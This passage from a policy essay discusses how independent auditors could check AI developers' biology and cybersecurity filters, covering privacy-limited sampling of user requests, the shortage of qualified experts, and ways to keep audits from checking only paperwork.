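Reading users' requests also intrudes on their privacy, but the sample can be small. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 2,000 requests each quarter would be about one in 456,000. The auditor could read them on the developer's premises after software had removed names and account details, and take away only the counts. Anthropic deletes most traffic on its strongest models after 30 days, so the auditor would need to draw its samples at least monthly. Some requests would still identify the person who wrote them, and the developer should tell users that an auditor may read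 a few.

### Scarce experts and paper audits

Few people understand both pathogens and AI filters, and many of them work for the developers. METR already assesses Anthropic and OpenAI. If every state and country demanded its own audit, the same small group would spend its time repeating similar work.

Much of an audit doesn't need these specialists, though. A statistician can check error rates, and an ordinary auditor can compare a change log with stored settings. Biologists are needed mainly to judge sampled requests. Reviewing 2,000 requests at three minutes each takes 100 hours, or 200 if a second expert also reads every one. States could accept one another's audits and start with the biology and cybersecurity filters on the most capable models, where a bad cutoff could do the most harm.

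The last objection is that an audit may check only paperwork. Accredited forensic laboratories in Manchester, Washington and Austin support this objection, since they had procedures and inspectors and still failed. Likewise, a developer could have an approved form for every cutoff change while its filter missed half of all attacks.

A law can reduce this risk by specifying what the auditor must do as well as what the company must keep. It could require the auditor to rerun the classifier on prompts the developer has never seen, draw its own samples and send blind tests. A second auditor could then repeat a random tenth of the work without seeing the first auditor's results. Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether its audits will work this way.
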